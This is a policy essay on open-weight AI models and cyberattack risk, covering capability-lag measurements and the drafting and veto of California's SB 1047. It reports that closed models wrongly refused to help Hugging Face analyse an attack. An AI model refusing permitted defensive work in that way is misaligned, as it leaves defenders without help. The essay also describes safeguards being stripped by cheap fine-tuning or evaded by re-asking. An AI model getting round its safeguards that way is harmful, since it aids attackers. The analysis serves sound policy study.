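The Firefox study also doesn't settle how large the marginal risk is, meaning the expected harm if a developer publishes a model minus the expected harm if it does not. Much of the disagreement is about the expected harm without publication.

| Comparison | What GLM-5.3 seems to add for an attacker | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A great deal: working browser attacks in a day or two for about $1,000 | Ignores the other models the attacker could use |
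| A search engine | Almost as much, because a search can find a published fix but can't turn it into an attack | Suits models that only supply information |
| Closed models on general sale | Less, though it depends on how well the seller detects misuse | Safeguards on closed models also fail |
| Closed models that only approved customers can use | Little ability that the developer's approved customers lack | Most attackers are not approved customers |

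The comparison with search engines was popular in 2023 and 2024, when people mostly worried that chatbots would explain dangerous things. It supported the coalition's case on biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which a language model did not significantly increase access to the relevant information, compared with the internet alone. But a search engine is a poor comparison for a model that carries out the work itself.

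The comparison with closed models now matters most, and it has become harder to make. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it had kept from general sale. Given 410 attempts to build attacks on the part of Google Chrome that runs web code, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Most criminals couldn't get Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 added a lot to what they could do, even though the two models have similar abilities. As closed developers hold back more of their strongest models, "a closed model can already do this" becomes a weaker defence of publishing an equally capable one.

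The right baseline for judging an open-weight model's risk is the best other tool a particular attacker could actually get, with that tool's safeguards working as well as they do in practice. Developers rarely test against this baseline. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. They add that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because people will keep modifying the model.

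### How far behind are open models?

If open models trailed closed ones by several years, defenders would have plenty of time to prepare for each new ability. The main estimates put the lag at between four and seven months:

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability across many benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
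| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 15 cyber benchmarks, mostly on building attacks | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI combined scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the lag back to the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. Epoch used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. When the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

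Epoch thinks even its method may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests could overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

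AISI, the British government's testing body, looked only at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

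Those simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could breach a well-protected company. AISI also warned that the results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) broadly agreed, judging that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

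The evidence that the lag is shrinking is weaker than the public debate suggests. By AISI's tests, the cyber lag has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. On Epoch's general index, however, the average lag grew slightly, from three months before October 2025 to four months in 2026. Epoch's October figure for cyber ability is also no smaller than AISI's July one, although the two groups used different tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that its cyber benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can build an attack on a known weakness, so they are a weaker test of finding weaknesses or running a long operation.

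Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Anthropic's models.

### Why a shorter lag cuts both ways

If closed models gain a dangerous ability in January, open models gain it in October with a nine-month lag, or in April with a three-month lag. With the shorter lag, an open release adds less to what customers of closed models can already do, so its marginal risk is lower by that comparison. But the more capable weights also circulate six months earlier, nobody can recall them, and defenders have three months to prepare instead of nine. Both sides can therefore cite the same measurement of the lag.

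Assessments of marginal risk can also miss risk that accumulates, because if analysts compare each release only with the models already available, every step can look harmless while the total keeps growing. In Epoch AI's published scores, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 had 148.2 points in January 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had 149.9 in early April and Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 two weeks later. Both increases were under two points and well within the margin of error. But Llama 2 70B, one of the models the coalition was defending in 2023, scored 113.1. A regulator who approved each release because it added little to the last one would never have had a reason to stop. Analysts can address this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any capable open model existed.

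### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The letter's signatories say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to "detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members call open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", Axios reported. The coalition's best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2.

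Delangue of Hugging Face argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, telling The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect AI to favour attackers for two or three years before it favours defenders. A researcher at the security firm Dream described an attacker who built a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, then used it against government customers.

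The Firefox study supports the same conclusion. The model started from fixes published by Mozilla, a signatory of the July letter, so the attacker used the defenders' work as a guide. Epoch urged software makers to deliver fixes faster, but many organisations install updates slowly regardless.

Defenders also don't need everyone to have the weights, because a closed developer could give hospitals, software makers and security firms a version with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face's experience shows that a company under attack may not have the right permissions when it needs them. That is a reason to set up access in advance, which doesn't require publishing the weights of the most capable models.

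### Can safeguards survive modification?

The case for publishing weights would be much stronger if fine-tuning could not remove a model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed the safety training of Llama 2's largest version for less than $200 of computing, and weakened the safeguards of other models with about a hundred training examples.

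The problem persists in more recent models. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with a simple technique and found that the model still performed most ordinary tasks, Kumari reports. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek's V4-Pro by asking again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tamper-resistant models as a research goal. Filtering the training data would probably help less against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because cyberattacks rely on programming, a skill developers want their models to have.

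Developers also publish little about the safeguards they have tried. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for widely used open-weight models. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4, they found one paragraph on one kind of safeguard and no mention of four others. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies did more than they reported.

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the most prominent signatories of the July letter, published joint guidance for businesses that run open-weight models. They wrote that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights, according to Help Net Security. They advised businesses to check cryptographic signatures to confirm that a model is the one its developer published, and to add their own filters, access limits and human oversight. They also said that a system's risk depends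 on the model, its use and the controls around it, not on openness alone.

Microsoft and Nvidia concede facts in their guidance but have not changed their view on policy. The letter had already admitted that developers cannot control weights after release. The guidance, however, shows how much the coalition's answer depends on the goodwill of whoever holds the model. A bank can run an open-weight model safely by following all of the companies' advice, but a criminal will leave the filters off.

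### Are limits useless while others publish?

The last argument is that an American limit on open weights would be useless, because users would download Chinese models instead and the United States would lose influence without becoming safer. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued similarly that fighting over who could use Anthropic's strongest closed model no longer made much sense when freely available models were catching up.

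This argument is currently strong against a purely American rule. The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's May data all came from Chinese developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, was almost 11 points behind Kimi K2.6, a bigger gap than that between the best open and closed models. Blocking a similar American release would still have left attackers with the better models they had already downloaded.

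The argument, however, depends on foreign developers publishing their weights regardless of what others do. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations, eWeek reported. Anthropic's tests showed that the delay didn't produce lasting safeguards, but it is evidence that a leading Chinese developer will postpone a release for safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders. Governments have more to gain from an agreement covering both Chinese and American developers than from an American rule alone.

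Even a limit that only delays publication has some value. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before the same abilities spread without safeguards. A few extra months would help only the organisations that use them.

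## What would SB 1047 have required of open-weight developers?

Under SB 1047, a developer could have published the weights of a model that cost more than $100 million to train only after testing what the model could do once other people had modified it. The developer could not have published the weights if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. The bill would have required nothing of developers whose models cost less to train, or of people who downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it cheaply.

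Many of the best-known objections to SB 1047 concern wording that later versions dropped. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22 alone.

### What the final text required

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed and sent to the governor, applied its duties to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.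 No 2024 Llama model would have qualified.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other comparably grave harms also counted. Fake sexual images did not, although Kapoor and colleagues had found a considerable marginal risk from them.

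SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find outside covered models. A developer could not use this exclusion by arguing that a rival's covered model would have given the same answer.

Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe tests for critical harm and explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, the care a sensible person would take in the same position. After release, the developer would have had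 to undergo annual outside audits from 2026, sign annual statements, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would have combined testing requirements with liability, without requiring official approval for releases. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a later violation. Courts could also have ordered damages. Open-source licences routinely disclaim liability for what users do, but the bill would have voided contract terms that waived or shifted liability under it.

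### What the amendments changed

| | Introduced, February 7 | June 5 | Committee amendments, June 18 | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Adds fine-tuning from 3 × 10^25 operations | Fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the possession of "a person" | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, with an exception for standard licences | Only derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
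| When a fine-tuner takes over responsibility | Never | Above 25% of the original training compute | From 3 × 10^25 operations | Past both the compute and cost thresholds |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |

The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers most. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, did not identify the "person" whose copies had to stop running. Under a broad reading, developers had to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers, which is impossible once the weights are public. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for uses they could not control, and wanted liability to fall on the user who intended the harm (CalChamber,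 2024).

The June 5 version's shutdown requirement excluded copies obtained under a licence the recipient had not negotiated, which describes most open licences. The Chamber thought this wording too hard to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for the June 18 hearing, proposed a simpler definition that left out derivatives beyond the developer's control. It added that a developer could build the shutdown into its hardware, so downloaded models would not contain a "kill switch". The enrolled text also left out covered models beyond the developer's control.

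In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote that he thought it had always exempted open weights from the shutdown duty. He disliked this, pointing out that they were exempt because nobody can shut them down, which was the danger the duty addressed. The duty to report incidents had the same limit.

The rules for fine-tuned models changed more substantially. The February version counted every modified copy as a derivative of the original, so a developer might have had to answer for a model that someone else had mostly trained. The June 5 version made the fine-tuner responsible once it had used more than a quarter of the original training compute, and the committee replaced that share with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

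The committee doubted that its own rule was workable. Below the threshold, the original developer still had to guard against what others might do, and a very small amount of fine-tuning can change a model. The committee's analysis cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). That is 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens that, by OpenAI's account, are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. In August Wiener added the $10 million condition, which protected more fine-tuners but did not address this problem.

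One amendment made the bill stricter in response to an industry complaint. Under the February text, a developer was exempt from most duties if it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities in its model, even after experts had modified it. The Chamber called a later version of this exemption a "catch-22" because developers had to judge a model before training it. That overstated the problem, since a developer without the exemption could still train the model under the listed precautions and test it afterwards. The committee removed the exemption anyway, so every covered model would need a protocol and an assessment, even if it was plainly harmless.

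The $100 million minimum, added by June 5, was the biggest concession. Before that, the bill could cover a cheaper model if it performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Mowshowitz regretted the change because computing was getting cheaper. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. An efficient developer might eventually build a dangerous model for less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover it.

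### A startup that fine-tunes for $1 million

Suppose a startup downloads the weights of a covered model and spends $1 million on computing to adapt it for medical records. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, the startup has used 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the compute threshold for fine-tuning, and the $1 million is a tenth of the spending threshold.

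The startup is therefore not a "developer" under the enrolled text. It needs no protocol, audit, shutdown capability or incident reports, and it can sell the result. Ordinary negligence and privacy law still apply to it. It also doesn't have to find out how much earlier users spent fine-tuning the model. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published by the bill's supporters, a fine-tuner takes on duties only if it does the entire threshold amount of fine-tuning itself.

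Spending $15 million would not make the startup a developer, because at this price it would buy only 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and a fine-tuner has to pass both the cost and compute thresholds. It would become a developer only above $30 million. If the startup had instead downloaded a model that cost less than $100 million to train, neither it nor the model's creator would have had any duties.

### A $200 million model that someone else misuses

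Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A criminal spends $100,000 on 10^23 operations to remove the model's refusals, then has it attack an electricity grid, causing $600 million of damage.

The company's model is covered, and the damage is large enough to count as critical harm. The criminal has broken other laws but falls far below the threshold for being a developer. The company has no duty to shut down the criminal's copy. The attorney general's case would depend mainly on what the company did before it published the weights.

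The company would have a good defence if it had fine-tuned the model adversarially, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and found that the model gave attackers little help. The bill required reasonable care, and a careful developer can still be wrong. The company would have a weak defence if it had tested the model only with its refusals intact, or had seen dangerous results and released the model anyway.

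In that case the fine for a first violation could reach $20 million, which is 10% of the cost of the training compute. Damages are a bigger threat because the bill did not cap them, so they could in principle approach the full $600 million, plus punitive damages.

### Would it have ended open-source AI?

SB 1047 would have left most open-source AI unaffected. It did not cover the small and medium-sized models that researchers, hobbyists and startups mostly use, or any American open-weight model the coalition was then defending. Developers could have published even the largest models if the models passed the required tests.

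Critics had a better argument about incentives. According to CalMatters, Meta told lawmakers that fear of liability would make developers release fewer models. This would hurt companies the bill didn't regulate, because many startups rely on models that others publish, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted.

SB 1047's effect on the developers it covered would have depended on how dangerous their models were. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that the duty to prevent harmful modifications would make large open-source models hard to develop in California. The final text required only reasonable care, but no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. A developer would therefore have been legally safe publishing the weights of a model that couldn't help much with a catastrophe even after tampering, but for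 a model that could, the bill came close to a ban on publishing them. A closed developer with an equally capable model could still have argued that its monitoring and filters made release reasonable.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead even though the bill did not become law, so the prediction is poor evidence of what the bill would have done.

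Supporters also overstated their case when they implied that the bill hardly affected open source. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) correctly noted that most open-source models would escape the shutdown duty, but the bill imposed other duties too. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener said developers would not be responsible if someone turned an open model into effectively a different one. This was true only of very large modifications. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, and Consumer Watchdog understood the bill to leave responsibility for these cheaper changes with the original model's developer.

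### What a court would have had to settle

A developer that published a covered model would have faced considerable legal uncertainty, starting with what reasonable care means for a release that nobody can undo. Under the enrolled text, courts would have considered, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Most such developers in 2024 kept their weights private and could monitor their users. A court might have treated the lack of monitoring as a failure of care, or accepted it as part of open release and looked only at the quality of the tests. State guidance might have helped, but it was not due until January 1, 2027, a year after developers would have become liable for fines.

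It is also unclear whether a cheaply fine-tuned model counted as a "covered model derivative". Read literally, the final definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The criminal's $100,000 version would not qualify, so the company could argue that neither its model nor a derivative had caused the damage. On that reading, the bill would not cover the kind of modification that worried its supporters most.

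This was probably a drafting mistake. The Foley & Lardner (2024) summary of the July text describes a definition that covered every fine-tune below the compute limit, whatever its cost. The cost condition seems to have been meant to decide who becomes a developer. Lawyers disagreed about the final definition. Inside Global Tech read it as covering fine-tunes of at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the opposite of the printed wording. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as any copy or modified version. A court might well have agreed with the supporters, because the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. The court might also have found that the original model had "materially enabled" the attack, whether or not the modified copy counted as a derivative.

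"Materially enabled" had no definition either. In their summary, the bill's supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's actions. Under that test, the developer might have escaped liability if the attacker could easily have used a rival's model instead. But the exclusion for publicly available information was deliberately written to disregard what other covered models could provide, so a court would have had to decide how far the same principle applied to causation.

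SB 1047 would have required developers to reassess their safeguards every year. If a new fine-tuning method revealed a dangerous ability two years after release, the developer could take down its own download page and stop using the model, but the enrolled text did not specify whether that would be enough.

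## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and what passed afterwards?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, after venture investors, technology companies and senior Democrats spent months campaigning against it. Many of them argued that the bill would harm open-source AI. Newsom had publicly raised the same concern twelve days earlier but left it out of his veto message. Other evidence suggests that the concern helped defeat the bill but was not decisive. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information. New York followed with a similar law. Both laws apply to developers who publish model weights, but neither forbids publishing them.

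### How the campaign grew

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The AI Alliance already opposed it. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the Alliance said that "technically infeasible requirements" would defeat one of the bill's aims, which was to give academics and startups better access to AI.

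The wider campaign began in June. Rob Sherman, a senior privacy executive at Meta, wrote to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also objected that it would hold companies to standards that had not yet been written. Google made a more general business argument to lawmakers, claiming that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI.

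Y Combinator organised a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that the bill could hamper open-source AI and undermine competition (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, 2024). a16z wrote in its own open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). It also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives.

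The founders also claimed that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury. Developers would have had to send the state signed statements about their testing, and the penalty applied to deliberately false ones. Wiener called the founders' claim "categorically false", Transformer reported, but he dropped the perjury provision in August.

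That month prominent Democrats and academics joined the opposition, which made it a much greater threat to the bill. On August 6, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in Fortune (2024) that the bill would penalise developers, "stifle our open-source community" and hold back academic research. She relied partly on the shutdown duty, although Wiener had already narrowed it in June to copies that the developer controlled. Marcus pointed out in his reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that the bill dealt only with specific catastrophes and that companies had already voluntarily promised to do much of what it required.

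Supporters of the bill complained that Fortune had not mentioned Li's startup, World Labs, or its funding from a16z. World Labs had raised $230 million, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Readers should have known about the investment, because a16z was leading the campaign against the bill and making much the same argument as Li, though this doesn't prove that Li wrote the article to please a16z.

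Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener the next day with three main objections (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to support legal duties, that the bill dealt with hypothetical catastrophes and neglected present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination, and that liability would lead developers to stop releasing open models, on which smaller companies depended. She cited Kapoor and colleagues' paper on marginal risk and the NTIA report, which was about a week old. The academics who had asked for better evidence and the federal officials who had recommended monitoring were therefore already influencing the Californian debate.

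On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener a letter supporting the bill's goals and asking for changes to protect open-source developers (Mozilla, 2024). Unlike a16z, they did not ask him to abandon the bill. Mozilla later hardened its position and, in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" to open source and pursue alternatives.

An Assembly committee approved the bill on August 15 with amendments that Anthropic suggested. The amendments removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The same day, eight House Democrats from California (Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) asked Newsom to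 veto the bill.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, soon called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). Politico suggested she had another motive, since Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

The amendments did not satisfy the House Democrats either. On August 19 Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still urged the Speaker of the state Assembly to stop the bill. They wrote that the bill would push developers towards closed models, and that Californians could download derivatives published in other states. They also thought California should leave the subject to Congress. Their point about other states was weaker than it looks, because most leading American developers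 were based in California. Brice described the bill as a de facto national standard.

OpenAI also publicly opposed the bill in August. It preferred federal rules, and Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any particular provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Anthropic had said in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. After he adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

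The bill also had the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour on September 9. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author collected anonymous supporters' accounts of the campaign, reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had helped to write. The poll shows that voters liked the bill when it was described to them, but not that they would punish a governor who rejected it.

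The Assembly approved the final text on August 28. Astral Codex Ten gives the final votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, though other counts differ slightly. The bill passed comfortably, but without the near-unanimous support it had in May. Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it, and if he did neither, it would become law.

### What Newsom wrote, and what he left out

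In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave four main reasons:

1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the public could gain a "false sense of security".
2. It ignored how people used a model. It applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without asking whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
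3. It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.
4. It might hold back innovation, and it might not adapt quickly enough to a young technology.

Newsom's veto message does not mention open models, weights or the liability of developers for what others do with a model. He rejected the claim that only the federal government should act, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

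Some of Newsom's reasons don't match the bill well. The state could have changed the compute thresholds starting in 2027, so the bill could adapt somewhat, although its $100 million minimum was rigid. The bill also required developers to look for a short list of catastrophic dangers, rather than regulating a model's basic functions as such. Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten added that nobody in the campaign had asked for rules on smaller models.

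Newsom's reasons for the veto also have mixed implications for open weights. Rules about use would suit developers who publish models, because the duties would fall on the hospital or bank using the model. Many of the bill's opponents held this view, and NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers had told Newsom that the bill wrongly "regulates model development instead of misuse". But rules based on a model's danger, regardless of its size, could affect far more open-weight developers than SB 1047, which covered none of the American open-weight models available at the time.

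At a Salesforce conference in San Francisco on September 17, Newsom worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Lazzaro, *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge*, 2024). He also said of the AI industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that", and wondered which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical (Bloomberg, *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill*, 2024). His later veto message included the concerns about competitiveness and evidence but not the one about open source.

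Newsom may have decided that the amendments had dealt with the open-source problem, or that criticizing the bill for doing too little would sound better than repeating an argument Meta had been making for months. His public statements don't settle the question.

### Why did he veto it?

The best evidence that open-source arguments mattered is Newsom's remark at the Salesforce conference, which he volunteered while he was still deciding. The arguments also reached him through people he had reason to listen to. Li's article appeared prominently in the House Democrats' letter and in Pelosi's statement, where Pelosi called Li California's leading AI academic. From Meta and a16z's point of view, Li was an excellent messenger to Democrats. Even so, politicians can use an argument to justify a position they would have taken for other reasons.

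General industry pressure explains more of the opposition than concern about open source does. Google, OpenAI and the business lobby had other reasons to dislike the bill. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto, objecting to the bill's liability provisions, its shutdown requirement and its rule that computing providers verify their customers' identities. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other measures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. One was Ron Conway, an early investor in OpenAI, who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Transformer's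 *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that a16z hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist.

None of this proves that donors bought the veto. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the same 30 days, including one that made developers disclose information about their training data, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). He also signed a bill against addictive social media feeds for children despite opposition from Meta's trade association. But the 17 AI laws mostly dealt with particular uses, such as deepfakes and health insurance, and none made AI developers liable for damages from a catastrophe.

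A shared phrase is possible evidence that national Democrats influenced the veto. Lofgren wrote in her August 7 letter that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same phrase in his veto message to describe federal work on AI. His staff may have taken it from her letter or a later one, or it may be a coincidence. If they did use her letter, they adopted its objections about evidence and present harms but left out its objection about open source and its claim that the subject was a federal responsibility.

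Newsom didn't need much persuading to veto SB 1047, because he was already wary of over-regulating technology. At a symposium in May, before the founders' letter, Li's article or the Democrats' letters, he warned legislators that if they "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object", California could find itself in a "perilous position". In 2023 he had also vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy autonomous trucks, and he vetoed another version the same weekend as SB 1047.

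SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that he had said created a false sense of security in SB 1047, and its rules depend no more than SB 1047's did on where people use a model. It leaves out SB 1047's rules on damages and its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, which suggests that he objected mainly to those parts. He may instead have changed his position because his experts had reported in the meantime and the new Trump administration had made federal regulation less likely.

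Newsom would most likely have vetoed SB 1047 even if the open-source groups had stayed silent. He was already wary of it, and Google, OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce would still have opposed it. But without the open-source argument, Li and the House Democrats would have had a weaker public case, and a sympathetic governor would have found it harder to reject a popular bill. Nobody outside Newsom's office can be sure. He told the Los Angeles Times that a bill like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was", and he has not disclosed who that was.

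The coalition's influence on the bill's text is much easier to establish than its influence on the veto. Wiener said he had changed the bill to meet the needs of open-source developers, and two of those changes were a narrower shutdown duty and a $10 million minimum for fine-tuners. If Newsom had signed the bill, those amendments would have been the coalition's main achievement in California.

### The expert panel

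When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would help the state develop guardrails for AI. Critics noted that Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, would now advise on its replacement. Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on the marginal-risk framework and on measuring how much AI companies disclose, was one of the lead writers of the panel's report.

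The panel released a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It took no position on any bill but favoured transparency, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Its members wanted governments to check companies' claims. This approach was easier for open-weight developers to accept than SB 1047, because a company can publish its test results whether or not it publishes the model.

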